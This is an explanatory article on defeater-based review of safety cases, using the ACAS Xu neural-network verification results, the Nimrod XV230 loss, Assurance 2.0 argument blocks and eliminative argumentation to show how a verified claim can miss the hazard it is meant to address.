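# Defeater-based review: testing whether a verified safety claim addresses the hazard

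## How a verified safety claim can miss the hazard

Defeater-based review examines the argument that a system is safe. Reviewers look for and record specific reasons the argument might fail, and approve it only after they have answered or knowingly accepted each one.

The review usually examines a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, starts from the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which ties safety to "a given application in a given operating environment". When the argument concerns another property, such as security, engineers call it an assurance case. The top claim is the conclusion that the whole case is meant to support. Narrower claims sit below it, and the evidence, such as test results, analyses and proofs, is at the bottom. Each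 step upward needs a reason why the lower items justify the higher one. The aim is to prevent hazards, which are states of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as fuel leaking near a hot pipe.

A safety case involves both verification, which establishes that a system has a stated property, and validation, which establishes that the property is the right one to want. Rushby points out that civil aviation has separate guidelines for the two, with DO-178C covering whether software meets its requirements and ARP 4754A covering whether those requirements make the aircraft safe. Software that meets every requirement can still bring down an aircraft if the requirements were wrong.

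A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or a step in an argument. Rushby's analogy is that a defeater is to an argument what a hazard is to a system. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) gives short examples of the three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason a claim may be false. For example, the claim that a valve will open is false if the valve is stuck. An undermining defeater is a reason evidence may be unreliable. For example, all the tests may have passed, but on a different system from the one in use. An undercutting defeater is a reason true premises may not establish the conclusion. For example, engineers may have resolved every doubt on their list, but the list may be incomplete. A relevance defeater is a reason to doubt that a true claim bears on the hazard, and most are undercutting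 defeaters.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The much-studied aircraft controller ACAS Xu shows how large the gap between a proved property and a hazard can be. It is the unmanned-aircraft version of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing. ACAS Xu tracks its own aircraft, the ownship, and a nearby one, the intruder. Every second it issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (carry on), a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees a second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees a second).

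The original design looks up each advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for certified avionics. Developers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table using under 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. It scores all five advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The networks were an early prototype, so findings about them don't describe a certified product.

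*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a solver that can prove properties of such networks. The user writes the network as a set of linear equations, plus one constraint for each of its 300 internal nodes, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. The user then adds the opposite of the desired property, and the solver searches for an input that satisfies all of these conditions. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample. If it can show that none exists, the property holds for every input in the range. Each node can double the number of cases, so in the worst case there are too many to check, but in practice the solver had to consider both cases for only a fraction of the nodes.

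One of the ten properties, which Katz and colleagues label ϕ3, has the plain-English description that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship, clear of conflict will not have the lowest score. In other words, the network will order a turn. The formal version applies when all of the following hold:

- the aircraft are between 1,500 and 1,800 feet apart;
- the intruder lies within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead;
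- the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's is at least 3.10 radians, which is within 2.4 degrees of head-on;
- the ownship flies at 980 feet per second or faster, and the intruder at 960 or faster.

Katz and colleagues tested ϕ3 on 42 of the 45 networks, and it held on all of them.

At these speeds, two aircraft flying head-on close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet apart they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship about 22 feet sideways. The accident to avoid is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. If they already share an altitude, no advisory can prevent it, and advising a turn does no more good than advising "clear of conflict". If they will not share an altitude for another five seconds or more, which is the situation most of the 42 networks cover, they will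 have passed each other by then and need no turn. The time to act was earlier, since the networks begin operating when the aircraft are 60,760 feet apart, which at 1,940 feet per second is about half a minute before they meet.

Katz and colleagues designed their properties to check for needless turns, inconsistent advisories and strong turns issued too early. They did not present ϕ3 as proof that the aircraft would avoid collisions, and they left to future work the question of whether following the advisories keeps aircraft apart.

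### What the closed-loop analysis found

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop, meaning the networks and the moving aircraft together, second by second. They assumed favourable conditions: perfect sensors, immediate compliance with each advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Any collision under those conditions comes from the system itself, not from noise or a slow response.

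Bak and Tran's method works backwards from every possible near mid-air collision. It computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, keeps only the positions at which the networks would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision, then steps back another second. If the chain reaches a point where the aircraft are still outside the system's range, there is a complete path from a normal start to a collision. To keep the number of cases finite, Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings before feeding them to the networks. They then replayed each collision on the original networks without rounding, and used finer rounding where the collision no longer occurred.

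They had set out to prove the system safe, but the search usually found a collision in less than a minute. The collisions were real in the original networks, and they describe four of them in detail.

| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The network ordered a turn soon after the intruder came into range, but the ownship was too slow to get clear |
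| 114 | 1,100 | The ownship was already clear, and the networks turned it back into the intruder's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | The networks kept ordering a right turn in the last seconds, when stopping it would probably have avoided the collision |
| 111 | 390 | The advisory flipped from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

Speeds are constant in this model, and in all four encounters the ownship flies slower than 980 feet per second, the minimum speed at which ϕ3 applies. So although ϕ3 holds without exception, it does not apply to any of these encounters.

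The encounter at 114 feet per second is the most troubling, because the aircraft would not have collided without the system. The networks issued a weak right turn advisory 47 times in a row, then a stronger one. A check on one input and one output cannot find an accident that builds up over a minute. Bak and Tran point out that properties of a single advisory do not prove safety, which also depends on how the aircraft responds and which advisories follow.

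When Bak and Tran drew encounters at random from the whole operating range, with both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulations produced only about 17 collisions on average. Earlier evaluations had tested whether the system lowers the overall risk compared with flying without it, and a system can pass that test while occasionally causing a collision. The counterexamples refute the claim that the prototype avoids collisions throughout its operating range, even in ideal conditions, but they do not show that it was worse than having no system.

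### Four ways for a claim to fail

A claim can fail to support a safety case because it is false, irrelevant to the hazard, relevant but too weak to exclude the hazard, or about the wrong system or setting. The ACAS Xu work has an example of each.

ϕ8 was false. It required one network, after a weak left turn and with a large vertical separation, either to repeat the weak left or to give clear of conflict. The solver found an input for which it did neither, and the developers planned to retrain it. Even a reported proof can turn out false. The solver works in rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions against rounding error do not guarantee a sound result.

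ϕ1 is irrelevant to collisions. It puts a ceiling on the score for clear of conflict when the intruder is far away and much slower than the ownship, which matters for avoiding needless alerts. A network that gave clear of conflict the lowest score for every input, and so never turned at all, could satisfy it. *UR4NNV*, a paper on a later verification method, nonetheless counts ϕ1 among ten "safety properties", as *UR4NNV* (2024) calls the whole set.

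The simulations were relevant but too weak. They measured collisions directly, and a good result does make a bad system less likely. But 1.5 million encounters can easily miss the rare combinations of speed and angle that lead to a collision. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, a batch of that size contained 0.07 collisions on average, so most batches had none, even though such collisions can happen.

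A verified safety claim can be true but describe the wrong system. Bak and Tran proved that the version of the system with rounded inputs never has a near mid-air collision when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They also warn that this does not make the original, unrounded version safe, so citing the proof in a safety case for the original networks would not show that they are safe. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for recording doubts about assurance cases, lists this kind of mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the claim as one of the grounds for raising a defeater.

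The English version of ϕ3 sounds relevant but weak, since turning away from an oncoming aircraft is surely part of avoiding it, but not all of it. The formula that the solver proved, however, is irrelevant to the collision hazard, because within its bounds the advisory makes no difference to whether the aircraft collide. A network that called an oncoming aircraft at 1,500 feet "clear of conflict" would be suspect everywhere, so the proof serves as a spot check that gives some reason to trust the training. But a reviewer should not count it as a barrier against collisions.

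### Why people choose the claims they can check

The available tools can limit which properties people verify. The 2017 solver accepted linear conditions on the inputs and outputs of one network, so people wrote properties of that form. Collision avoidance does not fit that form, because the aircraft follow curved paths and control passes between networks as the previous advisory and the remaining time change.

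Computing time also favors narrow claims, because it rises steeply with the breadth of the claim. Proving ϕ3 took just under eight hours over 42 networks. ϕ1 took more than four and a half days on the 41 networks where the solver finished, and the solver ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on ϕ7, which covers every position and speed in the operating range. An early attempt to prove closed-loop safety, on a simpler relative of the system with smaller networks and one fixed pair of speeds, needed 227 processor-hours. Bak and Tran's method later proved a rounded version of the larger networks safe at the same two speeds in about a minute, on a machine with 128 virtual processors. A proof that was impractical when someone chose a claim may take little computing a few years later, so a safety case that still rests on the old claim deserves another review. *Provably Safe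 Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) addresses a stronger claim, safety over unlimited time, for a related system that advises climbs and descents.

A proof is also appealing because it gives a yes-or-no answer, covers every input in its range, and looks better in a table than a collision risk with error bars. For people who build solvers, this appeal is legitimate, because a fixed set of properties lets them compare tools. But the properties then gain standing without anyone having justified it on safety grounds. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) still cites the ACAS Xu proofs as a sign that the technique has potential for real-world networks.

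The history of ϕ2 shows how loosely a property can be tied to the safety of the aircraft. Katz and colleagues defined it to mean that, for a distant and slow intruder, clear of conflict is never the worst-scored advisory. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks they tested. They then judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks lean towards repeating the previous advisory. They may well be right, but that means the property was at fault, and nobody questioned it until a proof failed. Nine years later, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) tests its tool on the same property but describes an output as unsafe when clear of conflict is the *best*-scored advisory, which is the sensible answer for a distant, slow intruder. This may be only a slip in the write-up, but people comparing solver speeds have little reason to notice it.

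Another problem is confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports a conclusion one already holds. Someone who sets out to show that a system is safe will naturally pick claims that are likely to come out true. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this bias among the main objections of Nancy Leveson, probably the best-known critic of safety cases. Defenders of the method take the objection seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) dismiss some criticisms as resting on false premises but call this one credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that producing a safety case without it is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

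### The Nimrod safety case

The best-documented example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had escaped and touched a very hot duct low in the fuselage, in a bay with no fire suppression. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he reported his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

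BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, prepared its safety case between 2001 and 2005 at a cost of about £400,000. Haddon-Cave, quoted in the aviation consultancy Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, concluded that the document was full of errors and missed the key dangers, and that preparing it with proper care would have prevented the loss. He traced the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved therefore came to treat the safety case as paperwork, recording what they believed they already knew.

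The thirty years of flying were some evidence of safety, but too weak to rule out a fire. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed the problems that the long record had hidden: a design that allowed fuel to reach pipes at 400 degrees, leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that alarmed nobody, an ageing airframe, and much heavier use from the late 1990s. In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, a duct of the kind later involved in the fire ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought that this should have been a "wake up call". He also criticised military safety cases in general for describing old aircraft as designed and ignoring their deterioration, which amounts to making claims about the wrong system.

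Unlike the subtle gap between proof and hazard in ACAS Xu, the gap in the Nimrod safety case was visible in the document itself. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and another 30% "Unclassified", and the fatal one was among those not properly dealt with. The document was still signed off during a PowerPoint session. The engineers and aircrew at the Nimrod's home base, who knew the aircraft best, had taken no part in the work, and few of them knew that it existed.

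Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would start from what could go wrong. In his speech, he also recalled evidence given to Lord Cullen's earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector had described auditors who followed the paper trail and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate for the circumstances.

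## Writing out the argument from the evidence to the hazard

An auditor can confirm that a proof exists, that it covers the current software and that the right people signed it without ever asking why the proof makes a crash less likely. Often the developers haven't written down a reason. The argument "The solver proved ϕ3, so the networks are safe" goes from evidence to conclusion in one step, so a reviewer can question only the proof. The reviewer's first job is therefore to get the developers to write out the missing steps, with a reason for each.

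More mathematics will not fill the gap between a verified claim and the hazard. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) quotes Cliff Jones, a pioneer of formal specification, who pointed out that the most anyone can prove is that a program satisfies its specification. Whether the specification does anything useful, he said, "is an issue which is not susceptible to mathematical argument".

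### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield had worked on nuclear reactor protection systems, and John Rushby on tools for proving software correct. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed a stricter method, of the same name, for building assurance cases. Many engineers saw assurance as slow, expensive and an obstacle to innovation. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed more rigour because they thought people waste effort when they can argue in any form they like. Their method allows only a few kinds of step, each with fixed obligations, so writers know what they have to show and reviewers know what to look for. Bloomfield and Rushby also wanted to guard against confirmation bias at every stage, since outside reviewers tend to arrive late. Honeywell, Adelard, SRI International and the University of Texas at Dallas have since built a software tool for the method, Clarissa/ASCE.

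In an Assurance 2.0 case, claims and evidence form a tree of steps that leads up to the top claim. Anyone who doubts part of the tree can attach a defeater to it. The case also uses theories to explain why a certain kind of evidence supports a certain kind of claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, explain theories with an example from a tutorial by Holloway. A teenager asks his father whether his friend Tim can drive him to a game, and the father wants an assurance case that Tim is a safe driver. Holloway's version rests on four points: Tim has met the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for safe driving, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. Most of these are easy to check, but Bloomfield and Rushby would leave it to people who study young drivers and know the accident statistics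 to decide whether they are the right four points and whether they are enough. Those experts would write a theory of safe driving by young men. The father's case would then cite the theory, and would have to show that it is credible and that it applies to Tim.

### The five blocks

Each step in the tree takes one of five forms, called blocks. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, derived the blocks from the structure of real cases. A block has a parent claim at the top and one or more subclaims, or some evidence, underneath. It also has a written justification, which explains why the lower items establish the parent, and usually a side claim, an extra claim that must hold for the step to work. In logical terms the side claim is just one more premise:

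side claim ∧ subclaim 1 ∧ … ∧ subclaim *n* ⇒ parent claim

Bloomfield and Rushby keep the side claim separate from the subclaims because the subclaims are about the system, while the side claim is usually about whether they are the right subclaims.

Concretion replaces a vague claim with a precise one. In *CLARISSA*, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of supporting "is correct" with "satisfies DO-178C", the aviation software guideline. The side claim must establish that the precise claim captures what matters in the vague one.

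Substitution uses the claim that model P has property A to establish that model Q has property B. A model here is any description of the system, such as its requirements or its code. Usually either the property or the model stays the same. For example, engineers can carry correctness from detailed requirements up to broader ones by showing that the two sets are equivalent. When the property changes, they need a theory that links the two properties, and the side claim is that this theory applies.

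Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as components, time periods or hazards. If the parts are hazards, the side claim is that the list is complete and that the argument covers the hazards both individually and in combination. The evidence might be that a competent team diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis.

Calculation works out one number from others. Varadarajan and colleagues' example is the average time to fetch data from a database, which depends on how often the data is already in fast memory and how long a fetch takes when it is not. The side claim covers the conditions under which the formula holds.

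Evidence incorporation connects a piece of evidence to a claim about what it shows. Its side claim, about provenance, is that the engineers tested the real system, judged each result by a trustworthy method, and followed the procedure.

### Deductive steps, valid arguments and sound ones

Bloomfield and Rushby want each reasoning step to be deductive, meaning that if the side claim and the subclaims are true, the parent claim must be true. Many safety cases instead use inductive steps, in which the subclaims only make the parent claim more likely. An inductive step leaves out some premise M such that W ∧ M ∧ S ⇒ C, where W is the side claim, S the subclaims and C the parent claim. In an argument that a system is safe because engineers have dealt with hazards 1 to 12, M is "there is no thirteenth hazard, and no dangerous combination of the twelve". A reviewer cannot ask for evidence of M until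 somebody writes it down. A writer who suspects a gap but cannot yet name it can add an unsupported claim, such as "something missing here", as a reminder.

The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the approach's name, natural language deductivism, as a pejorative, because most everyday reasoning is not deductive and treating it as if it were misrepresents it. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a safety case is not a debate, and have adopted the label "with pride". A more practical worry is that anyone can make any step deductive by adding the side claim "if the subclaims are true, so is the parent". Adding the side claim doesn't show that it is true, but it makes the doubtful assumption explicit, and somebody then has to defend it. Deductive steps don't remove the uncertainty, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the premises of a safety case are plausible rather than certain. They also ask only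 that steps be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary".

An argument is valid if its steps form a connected tree with a single top claim, and each branch ends in evidence, an assumption or a doubt that somebody has knowingly accepted. Software can check validity because it doesn't depend on what the claims mean. An argument from "the aircraft is white" to "the aircraft will not collide" is valid in this sense if someone has drawn the step. To be sound, an argument must also have true premises, and only people can judge whether the evidence supports its claims and each reasoning step holds.

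*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes evidence steps from reasoning steps, which matters for relevance. People accept an evidence step because of what they have observed, and a reasoning step by thinking about the system and what the claims mean. More testing or a better proof therefore cannot fix a bad reasoning step, although developers under pressure may well offer either.

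The tool treats every step as sound until someone attaches a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this to a tick-box because a defeater records the reason for a doubt. But a step nobody has read looks the same as one that three people have checked, so reviewers need their own record of what they examined.

### Measured claims and useful claims

Evidence normally enters the argument in two steps. The lower step establishes a measured claim, which states only what the evidence shows directly. The upper step, usually a substitution, turns the measured claim into a useful claim about what the evidence means for the argument.

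Bloomfield and Rushby's standard example is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). To meet this criterion, tests must make every decision in the code come out both true and false, and show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. The measured claim is that engineers ran tests based on the requirements and achieved this coverage. The useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code. The link between them is that the tests could not have covered unreachable code. This link depends on the tests really coming from the requirements, and on the engineers measuring coverage of the code that will run in flight.

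Varadarajan and colleagues draw the same kind of argument with a stronger useful claim, that the code has no unintended function. This claim is harder to support because a test can run a line of code without revealing everything the line does. The same coverage figure supports one claim better than the other, and a reviewer who saw only "MC/DC achieved" would not know which claim the developers meant. Neither claim shows that the system is safe, since the requirements may still be wrong.

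A wartime example shows how the step between the two claims can fail. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes, and had counted the bullet holes in those that came back. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot and the engine 1.11, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But "the fuselage has more damage than the engine" does not establish that "armour on the fuselage will best improve survival", because the count included only planes that had survived. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that planes hit heavily in the engine were missing from the data, and advised armouring the engine instead.

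Splitting the step can also expose a badly worded measurement. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) describe an analyst who goes straight from a test report to a claim about how rarely a system fails. The analyst then separates the measured claim, "passed N tests", from the inference about reliability, and adds a side claim that the statistical model is valid and correctly applied. The measured claim is almost worthless as worded, because nearly any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way are ignored. The analyst needs to claim "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures".

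### The ACAS Xu argument, block by block

Anyone who wanted to cite the proofs by Katz and colleagues to show that ϕ3 makes aircraft safe from collision would need an argument like the one below. They never made that claim themselves. The argument runs from the top claim down to the evidence, and each row supports a claim in the row above.

| Block | Parent claim | Supported by | Side claim |
|---|---|---|---|
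| Concretion | Aircraft using the networks are safe from mid-air collision | In every encounter in the operating range, the aircraft never pass within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude | This is what "safe from collision" has to mean for the decision at hand |
| Decomposition | The aircraft never pass that close | The sensors are accurate; the aircraft follows each advisory at once; given both, the advisories keep the aircraft apart | Nothing else can bring the aircraft together |
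| Substitution | The advisories keep the aircraft apart | The networks order a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead and approaching | Ordering a turn in those encounters is enough to prevent a collision in any encounter |
| Concretion | The networks order a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead and approaching | ϕ3 holds on the networks | The bounds in ϕ3 cover all such encounters |
| Decomposition | ϕ3 holds on the networks | ϕ3 holds on each of 42 networks | The other three networks do not need checking |
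| Substitution | ϕ3 holds on each of 42 networks | The solver reported no counterexample on any of them | The solver's reports are correct |
| Evidence incorporation | The solver reported no counterexample | The solver's output | The files come from the networks that will fly |

The argument is valid, and its lower steps are fairly well supported. To limit rounding errors in the solver, Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivots, the basic algebraic moves of the method, and restored the equations from the originals if it exceeded one millionth. This is decent support for trusting the solver's reports, though it doesn't guarantee they are correct. The three networks they left out handle cases in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft are roughly a minute or more from losing vertical separation. A turn may well be unnecessary in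 those cases, so the side claim about them looks defensible too.

The argument fails higher up. The bounds in ϕ3 do not cover all encounters with an intruder directly ahead, because they leave out any intruder more than 1,800 feet away. The side claim that turning in such encounters is enough is also false. A calculation block can show this by dividing the distance by the closing speed: a turn within those bounds comes too late to matter. The calculation takes a minute, but a reviewer has no reason to do it until somebody has written down the side claim.

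The claims that the sensors are accurate and that the aircraft responds at once are also untrue of any real aircraft. *Understanding* (2026), which relates Assurance 2.0 to the work of the philosopher Catherine Elgin, uses her term "felicitous falsehoods" for useful untruths, such as a model's simplifying assumptions. Side claims can justify them, though the paper recommends representing them more explicitly. Whether they do any harm depends on whether the argument is for or against safety. Bak and Tran assumed ideal conditions and still found collisions, which strengthened their case against the prototype. In a case for safety, the same assumptions leave out the sensor errors and delays that could cause an accident. A developer would have to state limits, such as a maximum sensor error and delay, and show that the advisories keep the aircraft apart within them.

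A better argument would replace ϕ3 with Bak and Tran's analysis of the networks and the moving aircraft together. Its measured claim would be that a search of 3.7 million cases found no path to a collision when the system uses rounded inputs and the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. A substitution from the rounded system to the original would fail, as Bak and Tran warn, but the developer could avoid it by flying the rounded system instead. Bak and Tran suggest this might appeal to certifiers, because the rounded system behaves like a large lookup table, usually with only a slight loss of performance. The developer would still have to limit the top claim to fast aircraft.

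### Where a checkable claim can replace a relevant one

In the argument above, a substitution connects ϕ3 to the top claim. A developer could instead have introduced ϕ3 in the first concretion, by defining "safe from collision" as "satisfies ϕ3". Every step below would then be sound, and the whole case would depend on one line that looks like a definition. Readers tend to accept definitions, so a convenient claim is more likely to go unchallenged there than in a substitution.

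A doubt about this step calls everything beneath it into question. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby acknowledge that if a concretion just below the top claim is challenged, the case may be establishing the wrong claim. Their tool passes doubts up the tree but not down, so the branches below still appear sound. They argue that no calculation can determine which parts need changing. This is reasonable, but it means a reviewer should settle the top concretion before reviewing the rest.

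Even careful researchers make simplifications at this step. Bak and Tran check for collisions only once a second to simplify the analysis. In their model, two aircraft flying head-on can close at up to 2,400 feet per second, so they can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second. An encounter could therefore include a near mid-air collision between two checks and still count as safe. Bak and Tran acknowledge this and note that the method could be extended to continuous time, but a safety case that used their result would need a side claim that no near mid-air collision occurs between checks.

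Sometimes more than one definition is reasonable. "Never collides" needs limits on how the intruder behaves, because a faster aircraft that is trying to hit the ownship may succeed whatever the system does. "Collides less often than without the system" needs no such limits, but it is a weaker claim. Simulation can test the weaker claim, while the stronger one requires a search of every case. The choice between them in a safety case should not depend on that difference in effort.

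At a substitution, a reviewer should watch for a change of subject. In the Wald example, "damage" became "survival". In the ACAS Xu argument, a claim about which advisory a network selects becomes one about the distance between two aircraft. A reviewer can compare the wording of the two claims and ask what theory connects any new term in the parent claim to the terms in the claim below it. For ACAS Xu, that theory would have to describe how aircraft move and how one advisory leads to the next.

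Reviewers may be less inclined to ask whether a claim addresses the hazard when it rests on a respected theory. Bloomfield and Rushby hope that experts will certify common theories in advance so that reviewers need not examine them again, which would save a great deal of work. The developers must still show that the theory suits their system, because even an excellent theory of test coverage may have no bearing on whether an aircraft turns in time. A theory can come with conditions that must hold before anyone applies it, such as a requirement that the specification use a particular notation.

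### What a reviewer needs before starting

Bloomfield and Rushby do not expect reviewers to rebuild a case for its developers. A case sets out reasons that should already have shaped the design, and it cannot create them afterwards. They warn that recovering such reasons late may be infeasible for systems that use machine learning, because these systems lack the designed structure that could supply them. If the developers cannot explain a step, a reviewer who invents an explanation hides the problem. The reviewer should ask for five things before reading the argument.

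The written argument starts with the exact wording of the top claim. If a document says only that the networks are "verified" or "safe", most readers will think of collisions, even though the evidence may concern needless alerts. When the claim is written out in full, including how close is too close and whether the claim is "never" or a probability, a reader can see that ϕ1 does not support it.

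The reviewer also needs to know what decision the claim supports, because evidence that is good enough for a short trial may be almost worthless for a fleet. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about 50%. Airliners need a critical failure rate of around one in a billion hours, which would take about 115,000 years to support by testing alone. If the developer doesn't state the decision, they can present a thousand hours without failure as support for either a short trial or a fleet.

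The system boundary determines which claims are possible. If the system is a single network, its outputs are five scores, and nobody can define "collision" in terms of scores, so a claim about the scores looks like the strongest available. Once the boundary includes the sensors, the aircraft and the switching between networks, that claim clearly covers only one part of the system.

The operating environment includes the speeds, altitudes, traffic and intruder behaviour that the system will meet. ACAS Xu is meant to work at ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, but Bak and Tran's proof for the rounded system covers less than a fifth of that range. When they lowered the speeds slightly, to between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision in the original networks. "Proved free of collisions" would be a fair description of the result if the aircraft always flies fast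 but a dangerous one if it doesn't, so reviewers need a written description of the environment to judge the claim.

The last item is the hazard analysis, with the method, the team and the full list of hazards. The argument normally cites the analysis without reproducing it, so a reviewer who has only the argument sees the hazards that the developers chose to address and cannot check for others. In the Nimrod case, the list showed how many hazards were still open. For ACAS Xu, the list should include the system turning an aircraft into the path of an intruder that would otherwise have missed it. A reviewer can then look for a claim that excludes this hazard. ϕ3 does not exclude it, because it only requires the networks to order a turn.

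## Eliminative argumentation: listing and removing reasons for doubt

A reviewer who has the written argument can still read it as its writers did, looking for reasons to agree. Eliminative argumentation is a method that includes the reasons to disagree in the argument itself. Under this method, confidence in a claim grows only when someone identifies a reason to doubt it and shows that the doubt is unfounded, so even a thousand successful tests add no confidence until someone can say which doubt they remove.

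### From Bacon to software engineering

Francis Bacon proposed the idea behind eliminative argumentation in 1620. He thought a list of favourable examples was too little evidence for a general conclusion, and he recommended ruling out wrong explanations instead. To find the nature of heat, for instance, a scientist would list cases where heat is present (such as sunlight and lightning), similar cases where it is absent, and cases where its strength varies. The scientist would then reject every explanation that did not match the lists. Graydon traces this history for NASA in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (2016) and notes that Bacon never worked out how to grade the confidence that remains.

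In the 1970s, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen proposed a way to judge how well evidence supports a hypothesis. One of his examples was von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch tested whether bees would return to sugar on a piece of blue card, and varied the smell, shape and other features in case the bees were relying on those instead of colour. Cohen held that a hypothesis gains support when it survives a new kind of test, and that repeating an old test may expose a mistake but cannot add support.

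Other philosophers were studying how people argue outside formal logic. In 1958 Stephen Toulmin pointed out that everyday arguments depend on a warrant, a general rule that connects the facts to the conclusion. The warrant often goes unstated and usually has exceptions. John Pollock called information that should make someone withdraw a conclusion a defeater, and distinguished rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. Henry Prakken later drew attention to undermining defeaters.

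John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein combined the two lines of work at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They wanted to know why a piece of evidence should make anyone more confident in a system, and found no adequate answer in the existing work on assurance cases. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012), they used Pollock's and Prakken's defeaters to find the doubts, and Cohen's theory to explain why removing those doubts justifies more confidence. They first called the approach eliminative induction, but had renamed it eliminative argumentation by the time of their full report in 2015.

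### The notation

An argument in this notation is a diagram whose main elements are claims, evidence, inference rules and defeaters. An inference rule is Toulmin's warrant written as an "if … then" sentence. Rebutting and undercutting defeaters begin with "Unless", and undermining defeaters begin with "But".

*Eliminative Induction*, a 2013 paper by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, shows how the elements fit together in an argument about the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that the key markings are unambiguous. A rebutting defeater to this claim is "Unless user errors were observed that are due to ambiguous interpretation of key markings". The developers offer logs that contain no such errors as evidence against the defeater. Their answer depends on the rule that if nobody observed any user errors, the markings are unambiguous.

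The evidence and the rule then raise doubts of their own. The logs may be inaccurate. The trials may have been too few to reveal the ambiguity, or the people or conditions in them may have been unusual. The developers answer these doubts with further evidence or claims, which can raise doubts too.

Each branch needs a mark to show where it stops. The 2013 paper uses a shaded circle, which means its authors see no further credible doubt. The 2015 report, as Graydon describes it, has two marks. "OK" on an inference rule means the rule is a tautology, so it has no exceptions, while "assumed OK" means raising another doubt seems unproductive. Diemert and colleagues use "OK" more loosely, for anything they accept without further doubt, and add "residual" for a doubt they have not removed but tolerate. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) also has a mark for branches that need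 more work, and treats an argument as invalid if any branch has no mark.

In the 2015 version, a reader could tell whether a branch ended in logic or in somebody's judgement. Recent diagrams use the looser "OK" for both, so a reviewer has to ask which it was.

### The three kinds of defeater

Goodenough and colleagues explain the kinds of defeater with an example adapted from Toulmin, the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. The unstated rule is that everyone born in Bermuda is a British citizen.

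If Harry has renounced his citizenship, that is a rebutting defeater, because it makes the conclusion false wherever he was born. If he was born in London, that is an undermining defeater, because it makes the premise false. He may well be British, but not for the reason given. If he was born in Bermuda to two foreigners who had not legally settled there, that is an undercutting defeater, because the premise is true but the rule does not cover him. He may have become British later by living in the United Kingdom and applying, but his birthplace is no longer a reason to think so.

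A reviewer can sort a doubt by supposing that it is true and asking what happens to the evidence and the claim.

| Kind | What it attacks | The evidence | The claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | May be correct | Is false |
| Undermining | The evidence | Is wrong | May be true or false |
| Undercutting | The inference rule | May be correct | May be true or false |

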